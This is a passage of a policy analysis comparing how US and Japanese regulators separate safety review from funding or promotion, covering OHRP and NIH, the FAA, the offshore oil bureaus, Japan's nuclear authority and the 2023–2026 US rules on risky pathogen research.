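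The old office had suspended research at several prestigious universities. In *OHRP Looks Back at Its First 20 Years*, OHRP recalls that many people took the move out of NIH to mean that the government wanted a more collaborative relationship with the institutions it regulated. If they were right, the reviewers gained distance from NIH but also came under pressure to be gentler.

In July 2001 the new office, OHRP, shut down clinical studies at Johns Hopkins University. Applied Clinical Trials' *Human Research Oversight Expands* (2001) described the shutdown as a warning to even the most eminent institutions. Over the next decade, however, OHRP opened far fewer formal investigations, according to HHS OIG's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017).

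| Year | Allegations received | Allegations that led to a formal evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 147 | 91 | 62% |
| 2005 | 154 | 43 | 28% |
| 2010 | 146 | 8 | 5% |
| 2014 | 142 | 5 | 4% |

OHRP said it had chosen to save its limited resources for cases that raised broad policy questions, and was settling more complaints by contacting institutions directly. It also judged 54% of complaints to be outside its jurisdiction in 2015, up from 10% in 2006. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *Testimony Before the HHS Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections*, called OHRP's enforcement "moribund" and accused the office of abusing its discretion.

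The inspector general drew a more favorable conclusion from the same data. Since 2000 OHRP had completed 492 evaluations and reversed only one finding, after an institution produced new evidence. None of the 45 institutions that answered a survey disagreed that OHRP had stayed independent of the agency funding their research. But a university under investigation can't know what NIH says to OHRP in private. The inspector general also did not check whether OHRP's decisions were right, and the reversal rate doesn't cover complaints that OHRP chose not to pursue.

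### NIH's objections to the SUPPORT ruling

NIH put pressure on OHRP over SUPPORT, an NIH-funded study that compared higher and lower levels of oxygen in about 1,300 premature infants enrolled between 2005 and 2009. In March 2013 OHRP ruled that the form parents had signed did not meet the rules on informed consent, and it told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led the study, to draw up a plan to correct the problem.

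NIH officials urged OHRP to reverse the ruling, and NIH's director co-wrote a journal article disagreeing with it. NIH officials also suggested edits to OHRP's follow-up letter. In that letter, sent in June, OHRP kept its finding but put the corrective action on hold. Public Citizen, which had obtained the emails and helped bring the complaint, accused senior HHS officials of knowingly letting NIH interfere.

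The inspector general did not find that anyone had given OHRP an order or broken a rule. According to the 2014 report, no law made OHRP independent or barred the secretary from dictating its conclusion. The problem is that NIH helped edit the letter in private, while the infants' parents had no similar opportunity. It was not wrong for OHRP to hear from NIH, since a reviewer who never listens to the sponsor will make avoidable mistakes.

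The dispute may also have affected OHRP's later work. According to HHS OIG, the office seemed more cautious by 2017. It sought permission from the Assistant Secretary's office before asking NIH for documents about a study that had not yet enrolled anyone, and as of April 2017 it still did not have the documents. Funding agencies sometimes took months to answer OHRP's routine requests. NIH reports directly to the HHS secretary, while OHRP is one level lower, so OHRP is in a weaker position when the two disagree.

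HHS also sets OHRP's budget, which averaged about $6.9 million a year from 2000 and hardly grew. In 2017, four compliance staff oversaw more than 13,000 institutions. In an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the compliance division's former director said that an investigation that began with a suicide in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute took "probably 60-70%" of the division's time.

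In July 2025 the government dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months in the post. Her dismissal shows how easily the head of such an office can lose her job. It is poor evidence that anyone was punishing OHRP for a ruling, because Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, describes it as part of a government-wide purge of employees.

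### Taking promotion out of the aviation regulator's duties

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies U.S. airlines and aircraft. From 1958 it also had a legal duty to promote civil aviation. On May 11, 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested recertifying the fast-growing airline, but the agency let it keep flying. After a 1988 fire on another airliner, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, but the FAA had declined because it thought the cost outweighed the benefit.

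That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and told it to treat safety as its highest priority. Offices and reporting lines stayed the same. The congressional negotiators wrote that they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. They also kept a duty in the law to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

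American airlines had far fewer fatal accidents over the following decade. The new wording probably explains little of the drop, because the industry and the FAA also began a joint safety programme in those years and aircraft technology improved.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that some of its staff had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. A House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Rewriting the FAA's mission in 1996 had not reduced its reliance on the manufacturer for evidence.

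The FAA also runs most of the country's air traffic control and checks the safety of its own service. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found 15,214 cases since late 2021 in which an airliner and a helicopter had come close near the airport. This evidence of danger was available to the FAA before the crash, but nobody outside the agency had the job of reviewing it.

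### The offshore oil regulator, divided and reunited

The Minerals Management Service was still both leasing and regulating offshore drilling in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. Reviews at the Interior Department and by a presidential commission called for "fundamental" reforms, including separating safety enforcement from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

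The interior secretary broke up the service by order in 2010 and 2011. Revenue collection went to a separate office. A new Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, while a Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs and enforced the rules. According to Newsday, the Obama administration said it wanted to end the old agency's conflicting missions. But both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary, who was responsible for both the development and the safety of offshore energy.

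The results of the split are hard to judge. The United States has had no offshore spill of that size since, but such spills are rare under any regulator. GAO reported in 2016 that restructuring at the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus back into one agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The revenue office stays separate.

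The order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives two main arguments for the merger. The first is that companies' operational failures, not the regulator's structure, caused the 2010 disaster. This is weak, because a safety regulator exists partly to catch companies' failures, and the reviews after the disaster still recommended separation. The second argument, about waste, is better, because the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems even though they shared regional offices and their staff did overlapping work. The safety rules adopted since 2010 also stay in force. But the order lists the administration's "energy dominance" agenda among the aims of the merger, so efficiency is not the only motive.

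Juliette Kayyem, whom President Obama designated to direct the national incident command for the spill, told E&E News that when one agency does both jobs, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm". The reviews at the time reached a similar conclusion. Three Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to examine whether the merger was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. They also objected to a proposed 20% cut in the two bureaus' combined staff.

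Burgum's order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. The director could create a separate safety office inside the agency, but would still be in charge of both leasing and safety. Burgum could end the earlier split between the two by order because a previous secretary had created it that way.

### Article 8 and Japan's nuclear regulator

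Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that took effect in 1996, is the main international rule on separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. It requires each country to give its nuclear regulator adequate legal authority, expertise, money and staff, and to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

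Article 8 covers the regulator's powers and budget, but it does not specify who appoints or removes the regulators or who can see their evidence. The treaty does not define "effective" separation. Because Article 8 requires only that functions be separate, a government can keep the promoter and the regulator in one ministry and argue that they work separately. The treaty applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land, so it does not cover America's weapons sites. Governments report on their compliance and question one another at regular meetings, but the treaty has no penalties.

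Japan had joined the convention by the time it took effect. From 2001 its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, nonetheless belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promotion and regulation during their careers. A separate safety commission in the Cabinet Office could check the regulator's work but had few powers. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency found the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch, and suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer.

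In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that the regulator and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power to the plant, but that the regulator had not forced the owner to act.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, led by five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of parliament. The authority is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and it holds most meetings in public. Most of its first staff came from the old agency. The law restricts their return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that they have less reason to please a future employer.

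The new regulator has shown that it can refuse a powerful industry. From 2013, operators had to meet stricter standards before restarting their reactors. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath reactor 2 at the Tsuruga plant. During that review, its staff discovered that the operator had rewritten geological records. The authority relies heavily on companies for evidence, so it needs experts who can spot problems with it.

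Under a 2023 law, the industry ministry now decides how long reactors may operate, instead of the authority. It can allow some to run beyond 60 years by not counting time they spent shut down. The authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe. Its commissioners approved the new arrangement by four votes to one, and the dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, argued that the change did not improve safety.

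### How the four cases score

The table scores each case before and after its reorganisation, with a single arrow marking each change. "Strong" means the agency sponsoring or promoting the work has no direct control over that step. "Partial" means the agency has some influence over it, or shares a boss with the reviewers below the head of government. "Weak" means the agency controls the step. The evidence score depends on how far reviewers can collect their own evidence and how much the public can see. All the scores are rough judgements.

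| Case | Who refers | Who decides | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects, 2000 | Strong | Weak → partial | Weak → partial | Weak → partial | Partial |
| Aviation, 1996 | Strong | Weak → partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Offshore oil, 2011 and 2026 | Strong | Weak → partial → weak | Weak → partial → weak | Weak → partial → weak | Partial |
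| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Strong | Weak → strong | Weak → strong | Weak → strong | Weak → partial |

Reviewers' access to evidence improved least. OHRP still waited months for documents from funding agencies, and the FAA still relied on Boeing's engineers. Even in Japan, where the reform went furthest, the regulator had to catch an operator altering its records. Moving a reviewer further from the sponsor can make access worse, because the people who know most about a project are then in another organisation and may be slow to share information.

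The other common weakness was a shared boss. The HHS secretary oversees both NIH and OHRP, and one assistant secretary oversaw both offshore bureaus. In each case the department could also cut the reviewers' staff or change their place in the hierarchy without new legislation.

Referral works well in all four cases, but it was the weakest part of the P3CO framework. An airline, a driller or a reactor owner needs a permit, so it can't avoid the regulator by deciding that its own project is harmless. Anyone can complain to OHRP, and institutions must report serious problems to it. Moving the HHS review group to another department would still have left NIAID in control of which pathogen research projects the group saw.

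## Arguments for keeping the review inside the funding agency

People who defend NIH's role in safety review mostly argue that a separate reviewer would know less, act later or refuse too much. Carrie Wolinetz, chief of staff to NIH's director from 2017 to 2021, made several of these arguments in written testimony to a Senate committee (*Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, 2024). She testified in a personal capacity, but she works for a government relations firm that specialises in research and higher education.

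She had also been an unnamed member of the HHS group that reviewed P3CO projects. According to the hearing record, *Risky Research* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025), she said the group had about a dozen members and that she did not object to HHS releasing their names.

Democratic senators Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim voted against Senator Paul's bill to create an independent board when a Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* doesn't give their reasons, so it isn't clear whether they objected to the board's independence or to something else in the bill.

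### The experts are at the agency

- Premise 1: Judging a pathogen experiment takes specialist knowledge.
- Premise 2: The funding agency has the people with that knowledge.
- Conclusion: The funding agency should do the review.

When Paul asked whether the Wuhan chimera experiments should have gone to the HHS group, Wolinetz said that reviewers need expertise to tell whether a project falls under the rules. She added that she was not a virologist and didn't know enough about this project to answer. Her reply supports the premise that review requires expertise but weakens the premise that the funding agency has it, because she was a member of the sponsoring department's own review group.

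Experts can advise a body they don't work for, as outside scientists do on NIH's merit panels. They can also move to a new agency, as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff did when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975. But a separate reviewer would still need help from NIH's program officers, who know a laboratory's earlier results and how well it has followed instructions.

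### Early review can change the experiment

- Premise 1: It is easiest to make an experiment safer before it starts.
- Premise 2: The funder sees the proposal at that stage.
- Conclusion: The funder should review it.

Wolinetz counts review before funding among the P3CO framework's strengths, because the government could refuse the money or write safety measures into the grant. The two bird flu projects that HHS reviewed in 2018 went ahead only after changes.

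But the funder can show a proposal to someone else before it releases the money. Drug companies must send their plans to the FDA before they test a new drug on people, although the FDA isn't paying for the trial. So the premises support reviewing proposals early, whether the funder or another body does it.

Wolinetz admits that the public can't follow the discussion in an early review, because grant applications are confidential until the agency makes an award. She suggests that agencies release the review committee's proceedings immediately after the funding decision, or give members of the public a formal role in the review.

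Reviewers who assess an experiment before it begins also have to guess at its risks. At the hearing, Wolinetz explained that scientists often modify a virus so that it causes a human-like disease in laboratory animals, and that they can't always predict what else the change will do. Someone therefore has to monitor the work after it begins, and the funder is well placed to notice unexpected results because it receives the progress reports.

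### The funder can stop the money

- Premise 1: A reviewer needs a quick way to stop a dangerous project.
- Premise 2: A funder can suspend a grant without first getting a court order.
- Conclusion: The funder should decide whether the project continues.

According to Wolinetz, universities often treat grant conditions as if they were law, because an institution that breaks them can lose its funding. Funding agencies have also used grant conditions to require foreign laboratories to accept inspections by American select agent officials, who have no legal authority abroad.

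A funding agency's power to stop a grant is an advantage, but the agency may be unwilling to use it. HHS suspended the EcoHealth grant in 2024, eight years after NIH staff cleared the chimera experiments. An outside reviewer could make the decision and require the funder to carry it out. Funders can also still end up in court, as NIH did when researchers sued over the grants it terminated in 2025.

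### One official should weigh benefit against risk

- Premise 1: Deciding whether an experiment is safe enough means comparing its risks with its benefits.
- Premise 2: If one body judges the benefits and another the risks, nobody is responsible for the comparison.
- Conclusion: The head of the agency responsible for the research should decide.

Wolinetz calls this comparison the central question of two decades of debate and says well-meaning experts will always disagree about it. Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted part of the argument when they asked that a senior official sign each approval.

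Knowing whom to blame for a bad decision is useful, but the agency that makes it doesn't have to be the sponsor. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks without having paid to develop it. A sponsor reviewing its own research may count the benefits to itself but only part of the harm to others.

### A safety body would refuse too much

- Premise 1: Officials get the blame for accidents, but rarely for cures that nobody discovered.
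- Premise 2: A body whose only job is safety gets no credit for successful research.
- Conclusion: It will refuse projects that are worth the risk.

Economists have long made this argument about the FDA. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, though some of the missing drugs may not have worked. Wolinetz applies similar reasoning to pathogen research, warning that people "lose sight of the risk of not doing the research". She argues that once COVID-19 was widespread, limiting research to the highest-containment laboratories would have drastically reduced the country's capacity to develop vaccines and treatments.

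ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, makes a related complaint about the July 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. It says the policy defines the forbidden categories so broadly that it will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. Someone could share these objections to banning research and still want an independent reviewer.

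The government that adopted the ban also funds the research, so leaving decisions with the sponsor doesn't prevent excessive caution. Congress could reduce that risk by legally requiring a separate reviewer to consider benefits and explain each refusal.

Lost benefits are sometimes visible, too. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA for faster access to drugs, and the agency sped up its approvals. Basic virology has no such group of patients waiting for a particular experiment, so this argument against a reviewer whose only duty is safety remains strong.

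### There are too few cases

- Premise 1: An agency needs regular work to keep skilled staff.
- Premise 2: HHS lists only four projects that went through P3CO review.
- Conclusion: The work does not justify a separate agency.

HHS reviewed fewer than one project a year, perhaps partly because NIAID chose which projects to refer. Paul guessed at the hearing that an independent board might see 20 to 100 projects a year, but said he didn't know. At 20 a year, the board would get a new case about every two and a half weeks.

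A separate body could also do other work. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist at Texas A&M University, told the senators that an independent authority should combine scattered biosafety duties, fund neglected research on laboratory safety and help train scientists. If the caseload stayed small, part-time experts could meet when needed, as NIH's merit panels do. The argument therefore applies to a large agency that only reviews research on pandemic pathogens, but not to a small board or a body with several duties.

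### The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976

HHS published so little about its P3CO reviews that they are a poor test of these arguments. NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources, have a much longer record.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments and asked NIH to write safety guidelines. They feared, for instance, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might spread among people. In June 1976 NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines that banned the most worrying experiments and set containment levels for the rest.

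Fredrickson acted as a funder because NIH was not a regulator. It could attach conditions to its grants but couldn't give orders to a drug company. He also wanted rules that NIH could revise quickly as evidence came in, and formal regulations take longer to change. Wolinetz notes that scientists were under great pressure to accept some oversight or face a ban, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

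Critics objected that NIH was writing the safety rules for research it promoted, only two years after Congress had voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1977 the Carter administration proposed giving the health secretary authority over all recombinant DNA research, including industry's. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted more separation, so his committee rewrote the bill to create an independent 11-member commission with power to regulate and inspect public and private laboratories.

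Biologists lobbied hard against the commission, with ASM among the leaders, and new evidence helped them. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, reported results suggesting that bacteria could join foreign genes to their own in nature. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill that autumn, and the full Senate never voted on it.

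Congress lost interest as the danger began to seem smaller, without having concluded that NIH was impartial. Much of the reassurance came from scientists whom the commission would have regulated.

The later record supports Fredrickson's case for flexibility. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979 and, according to Wolinetz, has amended them dozens of times. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the research. But the risk seems to have been low, so a careless reviewer might have had the same safety record. We therefore can't judge from this history how well a sponsor would review research that really could start a pandemic.

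NIH enforced its guidelines unevenly. Martin Cline, a UCLA physician, lost NIH grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. But after Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH found that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, although the guidelines required prompt reporting.

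In 1983 NIH approved what would have been the first outdoor test of genetically modified bacteria, at the University of California. A federal court blocked the test the next year because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects, and an appeals court agreed. The Environmental Protection Agency later took over the decision and allowed the test in 1987, so in this case the outside regulator was not too restrictive.

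NIH now wants to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified human pathogens. It would still enforce the rules through grant conditions, which don't bind institutions it doesn't fund. Fredrickson faced the same limit 50 years ago. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asks for ideas on encouraging those institutions to comply.

### Independence could mean political control

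- Premise 1: If scientists at the agency lose the review, someone else will choose the reviewers.
- Premise 2: Political appointees may choose them, or do the reviewing, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
- Conclusion: The review should stay with the agency's scientists.

A dispute over NIH grants in September 2026 made this worry more concrete. President Trump had told his budget director, Russell Vought, to draft an order creating a board that would decide which NIH grants to fund, according to Reuters' *Trump seeks to bring US health-research funding under his control* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Vought and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, would both sit on the board, and its decisions would have to be unanimous, so Vought could veto any grant.

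Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, objected to a political review of awards that scientists had already selected on merit. Patty Murray, the committee's top Democrat, warned that a single appointee could stop a cancer study "with no scientific reason at all" (Rosenberg, 2026, *Collins Warns Trump Admin Against NIH Funding Shakeup*). Research!America, an alliance that promotes medical research, predicted that more bureaucrats would slow medical progress "to a grinding halt".

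The White House dropped the order on September 23, according to an unnamed source in Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) called this a retreat "for now" and reported that Collins and Murray were discussing legislation to protect NIH's merit reviews.

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broader rule, under which political appointees at every agency would check that discretionary grants fit the president's priorities. Congress has barred the office from finalising the rule through December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). AIBS (2026), an association of biologists, joined 70 other organisations in asking Congress to block it. In mid-November Congress still had to decide whether to extend the delay, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs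 to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026). Ngun (2026), who works for a science advocacy group, says in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that some agencies have already started political reviews of awards anyway.

The proposed board would have chosen which research to fund, a much wider power than refusing unsafe experiments. Keeping safety review at NIH would also offer little protection from a determined president, who appoints both NIH's director and the HHS secretary. The White House retreated after senators who control NIH's budget objected, so Congress probably protected the scientists more than NIH's own position did.

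A new board with a veto would give politicians another place to stop research they dislike. Congress could limit that danger by letting the board consider only published safety criteria, requiring it to give written reasons for its decisions, and giving its members fixed terms. But fixed terms don't guarantee that members will keep their seats. In 2025, the president dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before his term ended.

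### Advice or decision

The arguments from expertise and timing support giving the funding agency's scientists an early say, but they don't require the agency to make the final decision. The argument about money supports having the agency carry out a decision to stop a project, whoever makes that decision. The caseload argument bears more on how large a separate reviewer should be than on whether it should be independent.

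The case for letting the agency decide rests mainly on the other three arguments: someone must weigh benefits as well as risks, a pure safety body may be too cautious, and an outside board may be easier for politicians to control. If Congress can't create an outside reviewer that must consider benefits and is reasonably protected from political pressure, it may be better to leave the decision with the agency and publish the reasons for it. If Congress can, these arguments are strong reasons to let the agency advise the reviewer but only weak reasons to let it make the decision.

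Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told the senators that trustworthy oversight must be "outside the chains of funding in either direction", meaning that reviewers should neither give out the money nor receive it. Wolinetz welcomed discussion of whether to "introduce independence earlier in the process", but she did not go as far as Esvelt.

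## US pathogen research reforms from 2023 to 2026

The US government has rewritten its rules for risky pathogen research twice since 2023. Both sets of rules required review for more kinds of experiments and gave universities more responsibility for identifying them, but left the final decision on whether a project went ahead to the agency funding it. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would take that decision away from the funding agencies.

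### What the government's advisers recommended in 2023

When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) finished its review of the rules in early 2023, the P3CO framework was only one of them. Two other policies dealt with dual use research of concern, which is research that someone could misuse to do serious harm with little or no modification. They applied to just 15 listed pathogens and toxins. The NSABB recommended a single combined policy, with three changes in scope:

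- review for misuse would cover any human, animal or plant pathogen
- a pathogen that was only moderately transmissible or moderately virulent could count as a potential pandemic pathogen, if it was likely to pose a severe threat to public health or national security
- work on vaccines and disease surveillance would lose its automatic exemption.

These changes concern which research to review, not who should review it. In September 2023, OSTP asked for comments on them and on giving scientists and their institutions the main responsibility for spotting risky projects.

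That October, a group of 27 people led from Johns Hopkins University supported all three changes in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues). They pointed out that in most of the population, early SARS-CoV-2 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected, so officials might have called it only moderately virulent. A rule limited to highly virulent pathogens could therefore miss an experiment expected to create a similar virus.

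The group also argued that an exemption for vaccine work gives scientists a reason to exaggerate how much a risky experiment would help vaccine makers. It said a safer method had already identified every mutation that the H5N1 ferret studies found to be important for transmission. It wanted reviewers to compare each experiment with what the same money could achieve for public health by safer means. This is a stricter test than asking whether an experiment has any benefits, since almost every experiment has some.

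Inglesby and colleagues took a fairly moderate position on the conflict of interest. They asked for independent federal review and for regulations that would cover privately funded laboratories, but they did not propose a separate agency. They suggested that NIH's merit reviewers flag worrying proposals and that the funding agency then explain in writing why it was or was not referring each one to its parent department. The agency could still decline to refer a project, but auditors could check its explanation.

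### The May 2024 policy

OSTP issued the combined policy in May 2024. According to NIH, it replaced four earlier documents, including the P3CO framework. Under the policy, scientists first assessed their own projects, and a review committee at their institution checked the assessments. The funding agency reviewed ordinary dual-use projects itself and referred work on the most dangerous pathogens to its parent department. The agency then decided whether to fund the projects.

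The funding agency's role shrank at the referral step, because universities now had to report potentially dangerous projects, but it hardly changed after that. Scientists and their universities both want the grant, which gives them a reason to call a project harmless, so much still depended on how closely the agency checked their answers.

COGR, an association of research universities, objected to the workload, saying the policy "vastly" expanded the list of pathogens, toxins and experiments that needed review. The policy was not due to take effect until May 6, 2025, so there was little chance to see whether the workload was a problem.

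### Executive Order 14292 and the disputed list

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but doing so took more than 14 months. Three days after the order, Schor (2025), in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told the scientists in NIH's own laboratories that the order's definitions now overrode NIH's version of the 2024 policy.

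NIH's instructions to outside researchers became stricter over the next six weeks. On May 7, NIH's *Implementation Update* encouraged them to assess their own research. NIH issued a second notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), on June 18 after guidance from OSTP. Under its terms, which the University of Maine quotes, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other research that met the definition. Grant holders had to review their ongoing projects.

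Deciding which projects the order covered caused a dispute within NIH. The director's office asked NIAID to identify every project that could meet the definition. According to an NIH post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID staff did so but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects were actually dangerous, and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause everything on it.

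Critics of sponsor review would expect an institute asked to list its own suspect projects to leave some out, as this one did. But the staff knew the science and may have been right to remove those projects, since pausing harmless research has drawbacks. The post gives only the leadership's side and omits the number of projects and the staff's reasons. Memoli had to satisfy a presidential order, which gave him a reason to pause too much research. The disagreement was over which projects to refer, and one official at the sponsoring agency settled it by overruling others.

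### Banned research and research that needs review

On July 28, 2026, the administration released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The ban covers any experiment that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

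The policy also has a category called potential DGOF research, which "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes. Agencies can fund this research after a special review. For example, the ban would probably apply to a virologist trying to make a bird flu virus spread among mammals, but if she were studying how the virus enters cells, and her changes to it had a modest chance of helping it spread, she would need the review.

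Whether a project is forbidden or only reviewed depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and something that "could potentially" happen, and the policy does not quantify either. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". OSTP had suggested nearly the same wording in 2023 to define "reasonably anticipated", the phrase GAO had criticised. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective and transparent criteria for what counts as DGOF.

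According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical treatments against its possible harm. An agency that thought highly of an experiment's benefits might use this footnote to argue that the experiment did not belong in the banned category.

### Who refers projects under the 2026 policy

Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. A designated official at her institution certifies the application. If the scientist thinks the project may qualify, she and the institution's review committee also write a risk-benefit analysis. The funding agency must check the statements for all the proposals it is considering and identify any risky project that the applicant did not flag.

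This improves on the P3CO framework, under which a few NIAID staff decided what HHS would see. The U.S. Government policy also lets the new review panel randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. These are statements that a project is not DGOF or potential DGOF research. Even a small random sample would probably expose an agency that was missing dozens of projects.

But the panel doesn't have to audit anything, and a large audit would take a lot of staff. If agencies received, hypothetically, 20,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter of them would mean checking about 20 every working day.

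The rules also apply to government laboratories, so NIH's own scientists must make the same statements as university scientists. But their institution's review committee would be an NIH committee, which leaves the outside panel as the main independent check on their work.

### The independent third-party review body

Potential DGOF projects go to a single government-wide panel, the Independent Third-Party Review Body (ITPRB). The policy guarantees less independence than the panel's name suggests. The funding agencies set up the panel, and its members, from fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, include government officials as well as outside experts. The policy doesn't specify who chooses or removes the members, how long they serve or who pays for the panel's work.

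The panel must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This is progress after the secrecy of the P3CO reviews, although the policy doesn't say whether the names will be made public. It also doesn't define a conflict of interest. NIH staff could help judge their own agency's projects if only shares and personal ties count, but not if working for the funding agency counts too. The panel may settle this itself, since it will write its own charter and procedures.

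A government-wide panel still has an advantage over the old HHS group, because officials from agriculture, defence or the intelligence agencies have less reason than HHS officials to protect an NIH project. But they may be lenient if their own departments also have projects waiting for review.

Most of the panel's evidence will come from the applicant. The scientist and her institution's committee write the full risk-benefit assessment and the plan for reducing risks, which NIAID supplied under the P3CO framework. The sponsor has therefore lost some control over the evidence, but much of it has passed to people with an even stronger interest in the grant being approved. The panel can ask the applicant for more information, and national security agencies must have a chance to contribute their own information.

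### Who decides under the 2026 policy

The panel makes what the policy calls a "final recommendation", if possible within 90 days, and the funding agency then decides. The policy doesn't explicitly require the agency to follow the recommendation. The ban may give the recommendation some force, because under the policy an agency can't lawfully fund DGOF research. But if the panel thought a project fell under the ban and the agency disagreed, it isn't clear whose view would prevail.

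The panel will publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The agencies will report to OSTP, the national security adviser and the White House budget office on the projects the panel reviewed, but the policy doesn't require them to publish those reports. The public might therefore learn that the panel objected to a project but not whether the agency funded it anyway.

In an emergency or for national security reasons, the head of a funding agency can ask for a review within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks, so the agency compares risks and benefits before the panel does. The policy bans projects in countries of concern. For projects in other foreign countries, the agency head decides, with help from other departments, whether the laboratory has adequate oversight, and does not have to involve the panel.

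The White House gained some of the power that funding agencies lost. The Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy, and its budget office receives the scientists' attestations. This change may appeal to people who worry about NIH's interest in its own research, but probably not to those who worry about political control of science.

### Setting up the panel

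Counting from July 20, agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set up the panel and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, because its opening section gives departments 180 days, or until January 16, 2027. In August, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) still described the panel as not yet created.

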